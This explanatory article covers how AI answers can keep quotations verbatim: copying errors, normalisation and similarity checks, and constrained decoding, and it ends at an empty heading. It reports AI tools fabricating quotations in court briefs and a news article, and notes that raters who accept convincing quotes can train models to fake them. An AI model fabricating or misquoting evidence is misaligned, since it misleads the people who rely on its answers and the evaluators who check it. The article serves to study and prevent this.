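# How quotations in AI answers are kept verbatim and made easy to check

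## Why evaluators need quotations they can check

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are programs that continue text. Many of their answers concern a particular document that the user has supplied or a search engine has found. The claims in these answers are hard to judge on their own, because a model's false sentences read as smoothly as its true ones. One remedy is to have the model quote a few words from the document next to a claim, so that a reader can compare the two. This works only if the quotation is real, which ordinary text generation does not ensure, so researchers have developed several methods to ensure it.

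Take an invented inspection report, four sentences long:

> The bridge is safe for cars. It is not safe for lorries above 12 tonnes until the east bearing is replaced. The 2019 report said the bridge is safe for all traffic. That finding is withdrawn.

Suppose a haulier asks an assistant whether a 20-tonne lorry may cross the bridge. The right answer is no, at least until someone replaces the bearing. But the report also contains the words "the bridge is safe for all traffic", and an assistant could quote them verbatim to support the wrong answer.

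### How a model writes a quotation

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are sometimes whole words and often parts of words. At each step it processes the question, the document and the answer so far, then gives a score to each of the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. Software then takes the most probable token, or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step.

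A language model generates a quotation the same way it generates any other sentence, one token at a time. After an opening quotation mark, the document's own words usually score very high, but the model still has to pick the right token at every position, so small risks of error add up. If the right token had a 99.9% chance at each step, random sampling would reproduce a 200-token clause exactly only about 82% of the time.

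In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured the source margin, which is the score of the correct source token minus the score of its highest-scoring alternative. At a margin of 5, the correct token is about 150 times as probable as the alternative, and at any margin below zero the alternative is more probable. In Qwen3-8B, a small open model, most correctly copied tokens had large margins, while errors had margins close to zero. In one trace, a model copying a long random key wrote "Ipv" where the source had "IPv", but copied the surrounding characters correctly. In another, a model asked to extract a full laboratory procedure from an article stopped after the first sentence, because the first token of the second sentence scored slightly below its alternative. A model can also copy past the end of a passage if the next source token still scores slightly higher than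 the alternatives.

The bridge report shows why such slips matter. A model that writes "until the east bearing is repaired" changes the engineers' job by changing one word. A model that tries to quote what the report says about the 2019 finding, but stops at the first full stop, leaves out the withdrawal that follows. Larger models make these errors too. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of three models from leading developers in the same tests, got 56% of contract extractions exactly right, though the task also required finding the right clauses and putting them in a data format.

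Repetition makes copying harder. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built strings by repeating a short block up to a length of 1,000 and then corrupting some tokens at random. The more of the blocks they left intact, the less accurately the models copied the string. They conjecture that models copy partly by position and partly by context. To copy by context, a model would look for an earlier place where the last few tokens occurred and write whatever followed them there. In the bridge report, the words "the bridge is safe for" occur twice, once before "cars" and once before "all traffic", so a model that matched only on those words would have two continuations to choose from. Wen and colleagues' direct evidence for this mechanism comes from attention patterns in a two-layer network they trained themselves, and their test strings are far more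 repetitive than prose. In *Copying Under Repetition* (2026), the leading models tested copied random strings accurately but failed on repeated ones. Contracts and official reports, which reuse stock phrases, probably lie somewhere in between.

Training does little to prevent these errors. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) argues that the usual training objective lowers the average error per token but does not guarantee that any one long output is perfect, and that later training for helpfulness may favour summarising over exact repetition. The paper does not measure these causes, but they fit the errors.

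### A brief with 21 invented quotations

The best-documented harm from fabricated quotations comes from an employment case, *Noland v. Land* (2025). The plaintiff's attorney drafted his appeal briefs with AI tools and did not read the cases they cited. Of the 23 quotations from earlier cases in his opening brief, 21 were fabricated. The California Court of Appeal published its opinion as a warning to lawyers.

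In one fabricated quotation, which came with page numbers, the court in *Schimmel v. Levin* explains why a party may not file repeated motions for summary judgment (requests to decide a case without a trial). *Schimmel* is a real decision, but it never mentions summary judgment. Another fabricated quotation attributed the phrase "frivolous litigation tactics" to a real case in which the word "frivolous" does not appear.

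The court imposed a $10,000 sanction on the attorney, ordered him to give his client a copy of the opinion and directed its clerk to send one to the State Bar. The judges said they could have struck the brief or dismissed the appeal. They decided the appeal on the merits instead, partly because nothing indicated that the plaintiff knew what her lawyer had filed, and ruled against her.

Two chances to catch the fabrications had already been missed. Mixon, a managing attorney at the same court, reports in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* that the lawyer had used ChatGPT to improve the brief and then run it through Claude, Gemini and Grok, and the fake quotations remained after all three. The opposing lawyers did not alert the court either, and apparently learned of the problem only when the judges demanded an explanation. The judges found the appeal frivolous but refused to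 award them their legal fees, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025). Anyone with access to the cases could have exposed the fabrications by searching each named opinion for the quoted words.

AI tools can make up quotations even when they have the source text, not only when they write from memory, as a case from 2026 suggests. In February the technology site Ars Technica published an article with quotations that an AI tool had made up, and withdrew it two days later. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) called this a serious failure of the site's standards. By the reporter's account, which Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes* reproduces, he wanted verbatim material from a blog post and, when one tool refused to process it, pasted the post into ChatGPT. He lost his job, as TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated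 Quotes* records.

In September New Mexico's Supreme Court fined a defence lawyer $5,000 and held him in contempt over a murder appeal. He had given ChatGPT a transcript of the trial, and his brief contained testimony from witnesses who did not exist, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. It is not clear from the article whether the invented testimony was in quotation marks.

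Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number is growing each year. They also gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight successive ChatGPT models. The share of invented or mismatched case citations fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. The series stops in late 2025, so later models may do better. These figures also leave out false quotations from real cases, the most common fault in the *Noland* brief.

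### Who evaluates, and what a quotation saves them

An evaluator is the person or model that judges an answer. For the haulier and the judge's clerk, evaluating an answer means deciding whether to act on it. In debate experiments, where two models argue for opposing answers, the evaluator is called the judge.

Raters have a less visible role but more influence, because developers use their judgements to train models. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind trained a model called GopherCite this way. Contractors saw a question and two candidate answers, each split into a claim and a quotation. They marked whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply in a conversation, and whether the quotation supported it. They could mark an answer as supported only if the evidence convinced them, without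 any further information, that the whole answer was true. They then chose the answer they preferred. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict these judgements, and further training steered GopherCite towards answers that the reward model scored highly.

A rater's mistake affects more than one answer. If raters accept convincing quotations without knowing whether they are genuine, training rewards the model for writing convincing quotations, genuine or not. GopherCite had a safeguard because software could restrict its quotations to exact text from the source. A system without one would depend on raters to check quotations against the source.

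The practical case for quoting is that few evaluators have time to look very far for evidence. Menick and colleagues contrast their system with LaMDA, a Google model of the same period that backed its answers with a web address. An address leaves the evaluator with a whole page to read, while a quotation gives them a line or two to compare with the claim. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviewed 134 papers on text generation with evidence, found in a February 2025 literature search, and only 13% aimed at quotation. In most of the papers, the evidence was a whole document or a paragraph.

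A quotation saves an evaluator time only if the evaluator can trust that the words are in the source. Otherwise, the evaluator has to open the document, find the passage and compare the two. A reader can confirm a genuine quotation by finding it once, but to be sure that a quotation is false, the reader has to search the whole source, allow for small differences in wording or punctuation, and perhaps consider whether the model named the wrong document. Liu and colleagues note that when the people who file briefs skip these checks, the work passes to opposing lawyers, clerks and judges, and that people without a lawyer often lack access to the commercial databases that hold the cases.

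### Six questions about one quotation

Suppose the assistant tells the haulier that a 20-tonne lorry may cross, and quotes "the bridge is safe for all traffic". An evaluator judging this quotation has to answer six questions, and the answers differ.

1. Are the words in the source? Yes. All seven stand in the report exactly as quoted.
2. Where are they? In the third sentence. Since part of the phrase also occurs in the first sentence, the haulier needs the position and not just the name of the document.
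3. What does the surrounding text say? The words just before the quotation attribute the finding to an earlier report, and the sentence after it withdraws the finding.
4. Do the words support the claim? Read alone they do, because "all traffic" includes a 20-tonne lorry. Read in their place they do not. Support can also fail when nothing is missing: the report calls the bridge safe for cars and unsafe for lorries above 12 tonnes, and neither sentence settles the matter for a lorry of 10 tonnes.
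5. Did the answer rest on them? The assistant may have assumed that any open bridge can carry lorries, and found a phrase to match. GopherCite wrote its claim first and its quotation second, and Menick and colleagues state that they made no attempt to guarantee that the quotation reflects the reason for the claim. The order proves little by itself, since the model had the source text in view from the start.
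6. Is the source right? An inspector can misjudge a bearing. GopherCite accepted whatever documents Google Search returned, and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to trip models up, Menick and colleagues found that claims with supporting evidence could still be false.

The same distinctions turn up in court. The errors that Liu and colleagues list include misquotes, where the exact words are missing from the case; wrong page references, where the case is correct but the page is not; and misrepresented content, where a real case does not support the point. The *Noland* brief contained misrepresented content as well as fake quotations. It cited *Peake v. Underwood* as a ruling that a second attempt to end a case early, without new facts or law, deserves sanctions. *Peake* concerns sanctions for a frivolous pleading and does not discuss second attempts. A program with the text of the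 case can find a misquote by comparing characters, but a person or a model has to read *Peake* to learn what it is about.

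## What makes a quotation verbatim

A program that looks for misquotes compares characters, so its developer has to decide beforehand which differences matter. Most readers would accept straight quotation marks where the source has curly ones, but would object if "not" had become "now".

Before comparing a quotation with its source document, the program normalises both texts by making a fixed list of changes, such as merging spaces. The quotation is verbatim if its normalised text contains at least one character and exactly matches an unbroken span of the normalised document. If normalisation changes nothing, the program searches the document for the quotation character by character.

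The result depends on both D and N. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) describes a database of plant and animal traits in which a language model backed its entries with quotations. A search of each species' stored description found 4,891,357 of 5,427,588 quotations, or 90.12%. Many of the missing ones may have been genuine. For about 246,000 entries, the model had taken its evidence from other fields of the database, so the program was searching the wrong D. The database software also put a backslash before every quotation mark in the stored text, and N did not remove the backslashes, so any quotation containing a quotation mark failed.

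The definition works on characters, not words, which can produce odd matches. The bridge report contains "12 tonnes", so it also contains "2 tonnes". If the report had called the bridge "unsafe for lorries", it would also contain "safe for lorries". A program can avoid this by requiring the span to begin and end at word boundaries.

### Normalisation, one step at a time

Computers store text as numbers, using a standard called Unicode, and two characters that look the same on screen can have different numbers. Most normalisation steps remove either these differences or differences in layout. Leaving out a step makes a program reject some genuine quotations, but including it may make the program treat two different texts as the same, especially when the step deletes characters instead of replacing them.

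| Step | Genuine quotation rejected without it | Different texts accepted because of it |
|---|---|---|
| Unify Unicode forms | "café", where the answer has a single character for é and the source has an e followed by a separate accent | "10⁵ cells" and "105 cells", if the step also flattens superscripts |
| Unify quotation marks | curly marks in the source, straight marks in the answer | the "safe" bridge and the safe bridge, if the step deletes the marks |
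| Unify dashes | "2019–2020" with a dash in the source, "2019-2020" with a hyphen in the answer | "−5 °C" and "5 °C", if the step deletes dashes |
| Merge spaces | a sentence that runs over a line break in the source | "now here" and "nowhere", if the step deletes spaces |
| Rejoin words split at line ends | "replacement", where the source has "replace-" on one line and "ment" on the next | "re-signed" and "resigned", if "re-" stood at the end of a line |
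| Ignore case | "it is not safe" in the middle of an answer's sentence, "It is not safe" in the source | "US" and "us" |

Unicode defines a mild and a strong version of the step in the first row. The mild one, NFC, combines letters with their accents, so it mostly merges different encodings of the same character. The strong one, NFKC, also replaces some characters with plainer ones. This helps with the joined "fi" in many PDF files, but it also turns 10⁵ into 105. The order of the steps matters too, because a program that merges spaces first loses the line breaks and can no longer tell which hyphens ended a line.

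Researchers use different steps to normalize text before checking a quotation against its source. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had fourteen models answer clinical questions from medical guidelines and support each claim with a quotation. Their program unifies Unicode forms, quotation marks and dashes, merges spaces, ignores case, and strips reference markers, list bullets and table markup. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) uses a stricter rule that unifies quotation marks and dashes and merges spaces but does not ignore case. If a source sentence begins "It is not safe" and an assistant quotes it as "it is not safe", the quotation passes the clinical check but fails the fact-checking one.

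A model that quotes accurately can look unreliable if formatting symbols are not removed from the source text before its quotations are checked. In *TenetBench* (2026), a model judged whether other models' answers broke professional codes of ethics, and quoted the offending words each time. A strict search found only 62.3% of its 1,343 quotations in the answers. In 288 cases the judge had copied the words but left out the markdown symbols, the asterisks and hashes that produce bold type and headings. Another 133 quotations were shortened or reordered, and only 85, about 6%, did not occur at all. Removing the markdown from the answers would have raised the match rate to about 84%. *TenetBench* also gives a rate of 93.7%, which includes the shortened and reordered quotations, many of which would fail the definition above.

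### Edit distance and similarity thresholds

Instead of listing every harmless difference in advance, many programs accept a quotation that is close enough to some span of the source. The usual measure is edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. To compare quotations of different lengths, a program converts the distance d into a similarity:

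similarity(q, s) = 1 − d(q, s) / (length of the longer text)

The program compares the quotation with many spans of the document and accepts the quotation if the highest similarity score reaches a threshold, for example 90%.

The bridge report contains the words "It is not safe for lorries above 12 tonnes", which total 42 characters. If a model writes "now" instead of "not", it changes one character, so the similarity is 1 − 1/42, or 97.6%, and a 90% threshold accepts a quotation with the opposite meaning. Leaving out "not" and one space takes four deletions and gives 90.5%, which also passes. Writing "isn't" for "is not" keeps the meaning but takes two edits, so it scores 95.2%, lower than the version with "now". Longer quotations can contain more errors and still pass, because a 200-character clause with 20 edits still reaches 90%.

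Even a small tolerance for edits admits a huge number of different texts. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, study how readily models reproduce text from their training data. They count a passage as near-verbatim if it is within a fixed number of token edits of the original. For a passage of 50 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are 1,225 ways to choose two positions and about a billion ways to fill them, so more than a trillion passages differ from the original in at most two tokens. Most are gibberish that no model would write, but some change a figure or drop a negation, and a model may well write those. Tolerance suits their study because a near copy of private or copyrighted text does much the same harm as an exact one, but that reason does not apply when an evaluator relies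 on a quotation as evidence.

Some published checks are looser still. *Models for minimalist RAG* (2026), a paper on small models that answer questions from retrieved passages, includes code that labels a quotation "exact" once its similarity reaches 0.8, so an altered quotation can pass. The code uses a different measure, from Python's standard library: twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of the two texts. It also compares the quotation with the whole passage instead of a span of similar length. A perfectly copied 42-character sentence from a 1,000-character passage therefore scores at most 84/1,042, or about 8%, and is labeled "inaccurate". To reach 0.8, even a perfect quotation has to be at least two-thirds as long as the passage.

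A program can reduce the risk by also rejecting any quotation whose numbers or negations differ from those in the matching span, whatever its overall score. This would catch "now" in place of "not" and "72" in place of "12", but it would miss "includes" in place of "excludes".

### Quotations without one clean span to match

A quotation with an ellipsis in the middle is not verbatim by the definition above, because its words do not form one unbroken span. Writers often shorten quotations for good reasons, so some programs match the pieces separately. Zhang and colleagues accept a shortened quotation if its pieces occur in the cited section in their original order. Their program ignores pieces of fewer than ten characters and requires at least two longer ones. This stops short pieces like "it is" from counting as evidence, but it also leaves them unchecked. For example, "The 2019 report said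 the bridge is … not … safe for all traffic" could pass even if "not" is missing from the source. The rule also sets no limit on the distance between pieces, so it can accept a quotation that misleads by joining words from unrelated sentences.

How a program treats ellipses can change a model's results considerably. In *VetScore* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026), six models answered veterinary questions with excerpts from research articles. Under strict matching, 80.2% of GPT-5.4's excerpts were exact, and allowing ellipses raised the figure to 92.6%.

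Square brackets raise a similar problem. They mark words that the person quoting has added or substituted, as in "[The bridge] is not safe for lorries above 12 tonnes", where the source has "It". A program can remove the bracketed words and match the rest, but it would then leave those words unchecked and accept "It is [now] safe for lorries above 12 tonnes", where "[now]" has replaced "not". An evaluator needs to see which words the brackets replaced.

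Many source documents are PDF files, which often record where characters stand on a page but not how they form sentences. Software that extracts the text has to infer the sentences, and it may keep hyphens at line ends or run two columns together. If the page is a scan, software must first recognise the characters in the image, and it can misread 12 as 72. The program's D is then the extracted text, which may differ from the page a reader sees. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) ran into this problem when it compared papers written by GPT models with the papers they were based on. The models had seen only the titles and abstracts, so the comparison left out every run of words that also occurred in the abstract. GPT-4o still showed slightly more overlap than the other models, probably because it had nearly copied the abstract and the filter missed some of the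 copying where the PDF text had different line breaks and hyphens.

Two written versions of the same speech can differ. *TimeStampEval* (McCammon, 2025) comes from work on an automated podcast that plays clips from the US Congress. A model picked quotations from the Congressional Record, the lightly edited official transcript, and software had to find the same words in an automatic transcription of the audio. The two versions split sentences differently, and one might have "U.S." where the other had "United States". The model could also change punctuation, contractions or a few words, even when told to quote verbatim. McCammon used string similarity to find a short stretch of the transcription, then asked a model to pick the exact sentences within it. On altered quotations, this was 4 to 50 percentage points more accurate than asking a model to search the whole transcription. A loose similarity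 threshold does less harm here than when checking whether a quotation is verbatim, because the score only helps to find the passage and the listener hears the speaker's own words.

A translated quotation normally has no verbatim match in the original. If an English answer relies on a French report, the assistant can quote the French and add a translation. The program can then check the French, but the translation needs a separate check.

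Very short quotations match too easily. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* accepts only quotations of at least two words and eight characters. In the bridge report, "safe for" and the stray match "2 tonnes" both just meet these limits, and "safe for" occurs three times, once after "not". A program can ask for a longer quotation whenever it finds more than one match. It can also estimate how often phrases match by chance, as *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* did by searching for the same 8- and 13-word runs in an unrelated paper from the same collection. Finding a phrase in the source proves little if it appears just as often in an unrelated document.

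### How often models misquote

In 2022, Menick and colleagues briefly trained models for GopherCite on highly rated examples. The largest model they tested then produced verbatim quotations about 75% of the time without the software that could restrict it to exact source text. The best current models do much better when they copy short passages from clean text.

Zhang and colleagues' figures come from 222 synthetic questions. Each model received the relevant guideline sections as plain text and was told to copy a short quotation for every claim. Kartáč and colleagues collected shorter excerpts on average, but their models had up to ten research articles to quote from and also had to give line numbers. In the table below, an "exact" quotation matches the source character for character and, in the veterinary study, also appears on the cited lines. The last column adds quotations that differ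 only in formatting or contain an ellipsis.

| Model | Measured by | Quotations | Exact | Exact, reformatted or with ellipses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Zhang and colleagues | 682 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Zhang and colleagues | 1,065 | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | Zhang and colleagues | 673 | 96.7% | 99.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Zhang and colleagues | 960 | 94.3% | 97.4% |
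| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Zhang and colleagues | 717 | 93.0% | 99.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Zhang and colleagues | 783 | 44.8% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kartáč and colleagues | 1,106 | 93.3% | 98.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Kartáč and colleagues | 1,983 | 88.5% | 96.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Kartáč and colleagues | 3,478 | 80.2% | 96.5% |
| Mistral Small 4 | Kartáč and colleagues | 2,118 | 41.5% | 62.1% |

Many answers can contain an inexact quotation even when a high percentage of all quotations are exact. In the clinical study, GPT-5.4 gave about four quotations per answer. If its errors were independent, roughly one answer in five would contain an inexact quotation, although most of these quotations would differ from the source only in formatting.

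Kartáč and colleagues also had Gemini 3.1 Pro classify whether each unmatched excerpt differed only in formatting, paraphrased the source faithfully or contained invented text. Its labels matched human labels in 89 of 100 cases. Five of the six models invented fewer than 2% of their excerpts, but Mistral Small 4 invented more than 14% and paraphrased about 23%. A paraphrase in quotation marks is still a misquote, but it may not mislead an evaluator who trusts it, whereas an invented passage provides no evidence.

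A good result in one set-up may not carry over to another. In *EVis+*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that helps geoscientists interpret their data by summarising findings from collections of research papers. GPT-5-mini wrote the summaries and backed them with quoted passages. They audited all 1,338 passages from eight collections, some from outside geoscience. For each passage, a program searched the collection for the most similar stretch of sentences, ignoring case, punctuation and hyphenation, and computed the similarity from the edit distance. Only 24.1% of the passages were exact. Another 41.9% were near-verbatim (at least 90% similar), 26.8% counted as paraphrases (60% to 90% similar), and the remaining 7% had no adequate match.

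The audit counts every quotation with more than 60% similarity to the source as grounded in the papers, which gives 92.7%. That figure is a poor guide to accuracy, because a quotation with "now" in place of "not" would still count as near-verbatim, and one with 60% similarity could report a different finding. The audit does not separate such errors from harmless slips. The system named the right paper in 95.4% of the grounded cases.

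GPT-5-mini quoted exactly in 96.7% of cases in the clinical study but only 24.1% in EVis+, which used a more forgiving comparison. The clinical prompt supplied plain text and asked for a copied quotation from a named section. In EVis+, the model retrieved passages from indexed papers, combined findings from several of them and filled in a structured record. Errors in extracting text from the PDFs may also explain some of the near-verbatim cases. No experiment has separated these causes, so an evaluator cannot infer how reliable a system's quotations are from the model's name alone.

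Models also misquote more when they lack the source. *GRACE* (2026) tested two small models on questions about Canadian law, with and without the text of the statute. Without it, both produced substantially more quotations that could not be traced to the law.

Models have had mixed results when extracting verbatim quotations from interviews. In *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025), a version of GPT-4o with added background knowledge picked out 251 excerpts, but 68 of them (27%) were summaries rather than quotations. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025) reports that 21 of the 273 quotations a model had extracted were checked, and all 21 were verbatim. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because even a random sample of 21 without an error is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 13%.

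## Constrained decoding of exact source text

A model can misquote because at every step it may write any token in its vocabulary. Constrained decoding limits the choice while the model is quoting. After the model scores the possible next tokens, software blocks every token that would break the match with the source document, and the next token comes from the rest according to the model's probabilities. Developers use the same technique to make models write valid JSON, a common data format, or pick a product name from a fixed list. For quotations, any span of the source document is a valid output.

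### The masking step

The software cuts the source document into tokens and numbers them from 1. While the model is quoting, the software keeps a set of live positions. A position is live if the tokens that end there match everything quoted so far. Each step then goes as follows:

1. The software looks up the token after each live position. These tokens and the marker that closes the quotation form the allowed set.
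2. It sets the probability of every other token to zero. This is the mask.
3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, Z, so that they add up to 1 again, and picks a token in the usual way.
4. It drops every live position that was followed by a different token and moves the others forward by one.

In symbols, if P(v) is the model's probability for token v:

masked P(v) = P(v) / Z if v is allowed, and 0 otherwise

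At the start of a quotation, there is nothing to match yet, so the model may begin with any token in the document. The software blocks the closing marker at this point because an empty quotation is not verbatim.

Suppose for simplicity that every word and full stop in the bridge report is one token. The report then has 40 tokens, 26 of them different. A quotation that begins with "is" could develop like this:

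| Quoted so far | Live positions | Allowed next |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | all 40 | any of the 26 tokens |
| is | 3, 9, 21, 30, 38 | safe, not, replaced, withdrawn, or close |
| is safe | 4, 31 | for, or close |
| is safe for | 5, 32 | cars, all, or close |
| is safe for all | 33 | traffic, or close |

The word "lorries" also follows "for" at position 13 in the report, but the wording there is "not safe for lorries". The mask therefore blocks "lorries" after "is safe for", which prevents the model from misquoting the report as "is safe for lorries".

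The mask also prevents one-word slips such as "repaired" for "replaced". Suppose the model has quoted "until the east bearing is" and gives "repaired" a probability of 0.60, "replaced" 0.35, the closing marker 0.01 and all other tokens 0.04 together. The mask allows only "replaced" and the closing marker, whose probabilities add up to 0.36. Dividing each by 0.36 raises "replaced" to about 97% and the closing marker to about 3%.

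The method guarantees that the quoted words occur in the supplied text as one unbroken span. If the software works correctly, this holds for any model, weak or strong, and there is no error rate to estimate. But the guarantee covers only the text the software received, so a quotation can reproduce scanning errors in that text. A developer who wants to remove line breaks or rejoin split words has to normalise the document before the mask uses it, and should keep a record of each character's original position.

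The mask does not control where a quotation starts or stops. A model can quote "safe for lorries above 12 tonnes" and leave out the "not" just before it, because the quoted words are an unbroken span of the source. A developer can prevent this by requiring quotations to consist of whole sentences. This makes quotations longer, and a model could still quote the sentence about the 2019 report without the withdrawal that follows it.

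Only someone who controls the decoding can apply a mask, because the software has to change the probabilities before each token is chosen. A company that accesses a model through another company's service can use this method only if the service offers it.

### Indexes for long documents

When the source is a single report, a plain list of the positions that still match the quotation is fast enough. The list is longest at the start and usually shrinks to a few entries within two or three tokens. A system that quotes from millions of documents cannot search them all at the start of each quotation, so it builds an index beforehand.

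The simplest index is a trie, or prefix tree. Each path from the root spells one allowed sequence, and the branches at any point are the tokens that may come next. A trie suits a fixed list, such as all the sentences of a document. It is wasteful if quotations can start anywhere, because it needs a path for every starting position. The 40 starting positions in the bridge report produce paths totaling 820 tokens, and an article of 4,000 tokens produces about 8 million.

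A suffix automaton stores the same information in far less space by merging points in the tree that have the same possible continuations. In the bridge report, "east", "the east" and "until the east" each occur once and end at the same position, so the automaton keeps one state for all three. A document of M tokens (with M at least 2) needs at most 2M − 1 states, so the 4,000-token article needs at most 7,999. The links out of a state give the allowed next tokens.

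For very large collections, an FM-index saves more space. It relies on a sorted list of all the places where a span could start, with occurrences of the same phrase next to each other. The software can therefore represent all the current matches with two numbers, the start and end of a block in the list, and each new token narrows the block. The index stores the text in compressed form and can be smaller than the text itself. It extends matches to the left, so a developer indexes the documents in reverse to allow quotations to be extended to the right.

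Speed also depends on where the index is kept. Language models run on graphics processors, while tries usually sit in the computer's main memory, so each new token has to be copied to main memory and the list of allowed tokens copied back. Ye, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models*, avoid this copying with a method that stays on the graphics processor. It adds each of the model's few highest-scoring tokens to the text so far and looks up the results in a sorted array of valid sequences. A binary search, which halves the remaining range at every comparison, needs about 23 comparisons for 5.9 million entries. Across 20 datasets, the method was up to 8.5 times faster than tries.

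Their arrays held short entries, averaging eight or nine tokens, rather than spans of a document. The same lookup should work on a sorted list of the text that follows each position in a document, but they did not test that. If the model's highest-rated tokens are all invalid, the software also has to search further down the ranking.

### Quotations that begin inside a token

Real tokens do not match words as neatly as in the bridge example. In many models, a token can include the space before a word, so "bridge" with a space in front and "bridge" without one are different tokens. In the report, "bridge" always follows a space, but a model would normally write it without the space right after an opening quotation mark. A mask that compares tokens blocks the version without the space because that token does not appear in the report.

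Similar problems occur inside words and numbers. A tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, may split "withdrawn" into "with" and "drawn" in one place and keep it whole in another, depending on the preceding text. If the document contains the two parts and the model begins a quotation with the whole word, the mask rejects a genuine quotation. The same can happen at the end of a quotation. Many vocabularies have a single token for a full stop followed by a closing quotation mark, but the source has only the full stop, so a strict mask blocks the combined token.

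One remedy is to give the markers their own tokens, let each quotation begin with a space, and remove that space before display. Another is to index the start of each possible quotation twice, with and without the space. Neither helps with words that the tokeniser has split differently.

The most general remedy is to compare characters. The live positions are then places between characters, and the mask allows a token if its characters continue the source from one of those places. Checking the whole vocabulary at each step would be slow, but the software can store the vocabulary as a trie and follow only the branches that match the source. Like a character search, a character mask needs a separate rule to keep quotations from starting inside a word or number. It also allows unusual splits of a word, such as "b" followed by "ridge", which were rare in the model's training data and may lead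 to poor continuations.

### GopherCite's seven states

An answer usually mixes the model's own sentences with quotations, so the software must detect when to switch the mask on. GopherCite writes every answer in a fixed form, with the claim in angle brackets, the document title in round brackets, and the quotation in square brackets. Percent signs before, between and after these parts distinguish them from ordinary bracketed text. For the haulier, the claim might be "No, not until the east bearing is replaced", the title "Inspection report", and the quotation "It is not safe for lorries above 12 tonnes".

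Menick and colleagues use these markers to move the software between seven states:

| State | What the model may write |
|---|---|
| Start | anything |
| Within the claim | anything |
| Claim ended | only the marker that opens a title |
| Within the title | only the exact title of a document it has been given |
| Title ended | only the marker that opens a quotation |
| Within the quotation | only tokens that begin or continue a span of the documents, or close the quotation |
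| Quotation ended | anything, including a new claim |

Because the claim comes first, software can calculate the probability the model assigns to an answer before any evidence is attached. It can also supply a claim written by someone else and have the model continue with a title and a quotation.

The guarantee applies only to text between the square brackets. In the claim, the model can write anything, including a made-up sentence in ordinary quotation marks. Developers who adopt this design should display the two parts differently so that readers do not mistake a quotation in the claim for a guaranteed one.

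The mask also checks the title and the quotation separately, so the quotation has to match a document the model was given, but not necessarily the one it just named. Given two inspection reports, a model could name the new one and quote the old one. GopherCite mostly avoided this problem when answering questions because it received one document at a time, produced several candidate answers from different documents, and then chose among them. A system that shows the model several documents together can prevent the mismatch by allowing the quotation to match only text in the named document.

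Menick and colleagues used masking when collecting their first training examples. The original Gopher model, given a few sample answers, found reasonable evidence but had difficulty copying it exactly, especially in long quotations. Their mask was an unfinished prototype, so later training still penalized quotations that failed a check.

An exact quotation can still be useless as evidence, as a comparison in "Teaching Language Models to Support Answers with Verified Quotes" suggests. Gopher, before any fine-tuning, answered questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. When it also wrote the quotations, with a mask restricting them to exact source text, raters found 20.7% of the answers both plausible and supported. When Gopher wrote only the answer and a program picked the source passage that shared the most wording with it, the share was 42.1%. Both versions showed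 raters text taken from the source, so the difference came from which text they saw and, because the prompts differed, from the answers themselves. Training on human preferences and choosing the best of 16 candidate answers raised the share to 66.9%.

### CriticGPT's forced highlights

OpenAI's CriticGPT reviews code written by ChatGPT. Its reviews consist of passages copied from the code, called highlights, each followed by a comment on what is wrong there. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) write that they force the model to produce highlights "with constrained sampling". In the appendix they explain that in practice they only add the marker that opens a highlight to the end of the unfinished review. The model then has to continue with a highlight, but they describe no mask on the words inside it, so it is not forced to copy the code correctly.

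The forced opening serves a search for better reviews. The software adds the marker and has the model write four continuations. A reward model scores them, and the software keeps the best two. It removes the signal that ends each review, adds the marker again so that the model has to find another problem, and has it write four continuations of each. After four rounds there are 28 reviews, four from the first round and eight from each of the others. The software picks the one with the highest value of

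reward score + bonus × number of highlights

A larger bonus favours longer reviews, which find more real bugs but also report more imaginary ones. With the usual setting, the chosen review has four highlights on average. For bugs that ChatGPT made on its own, raters preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones in 63% of comparisons.

The search therefore affects how much of the code the reviewer comments on. To make the highlights exact, one could add the masking step from above, with the code under review as the source document. This would take little compute, since the answers in the training data averaged only a few hundred tokens.

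### How masking changes the choice of quotation

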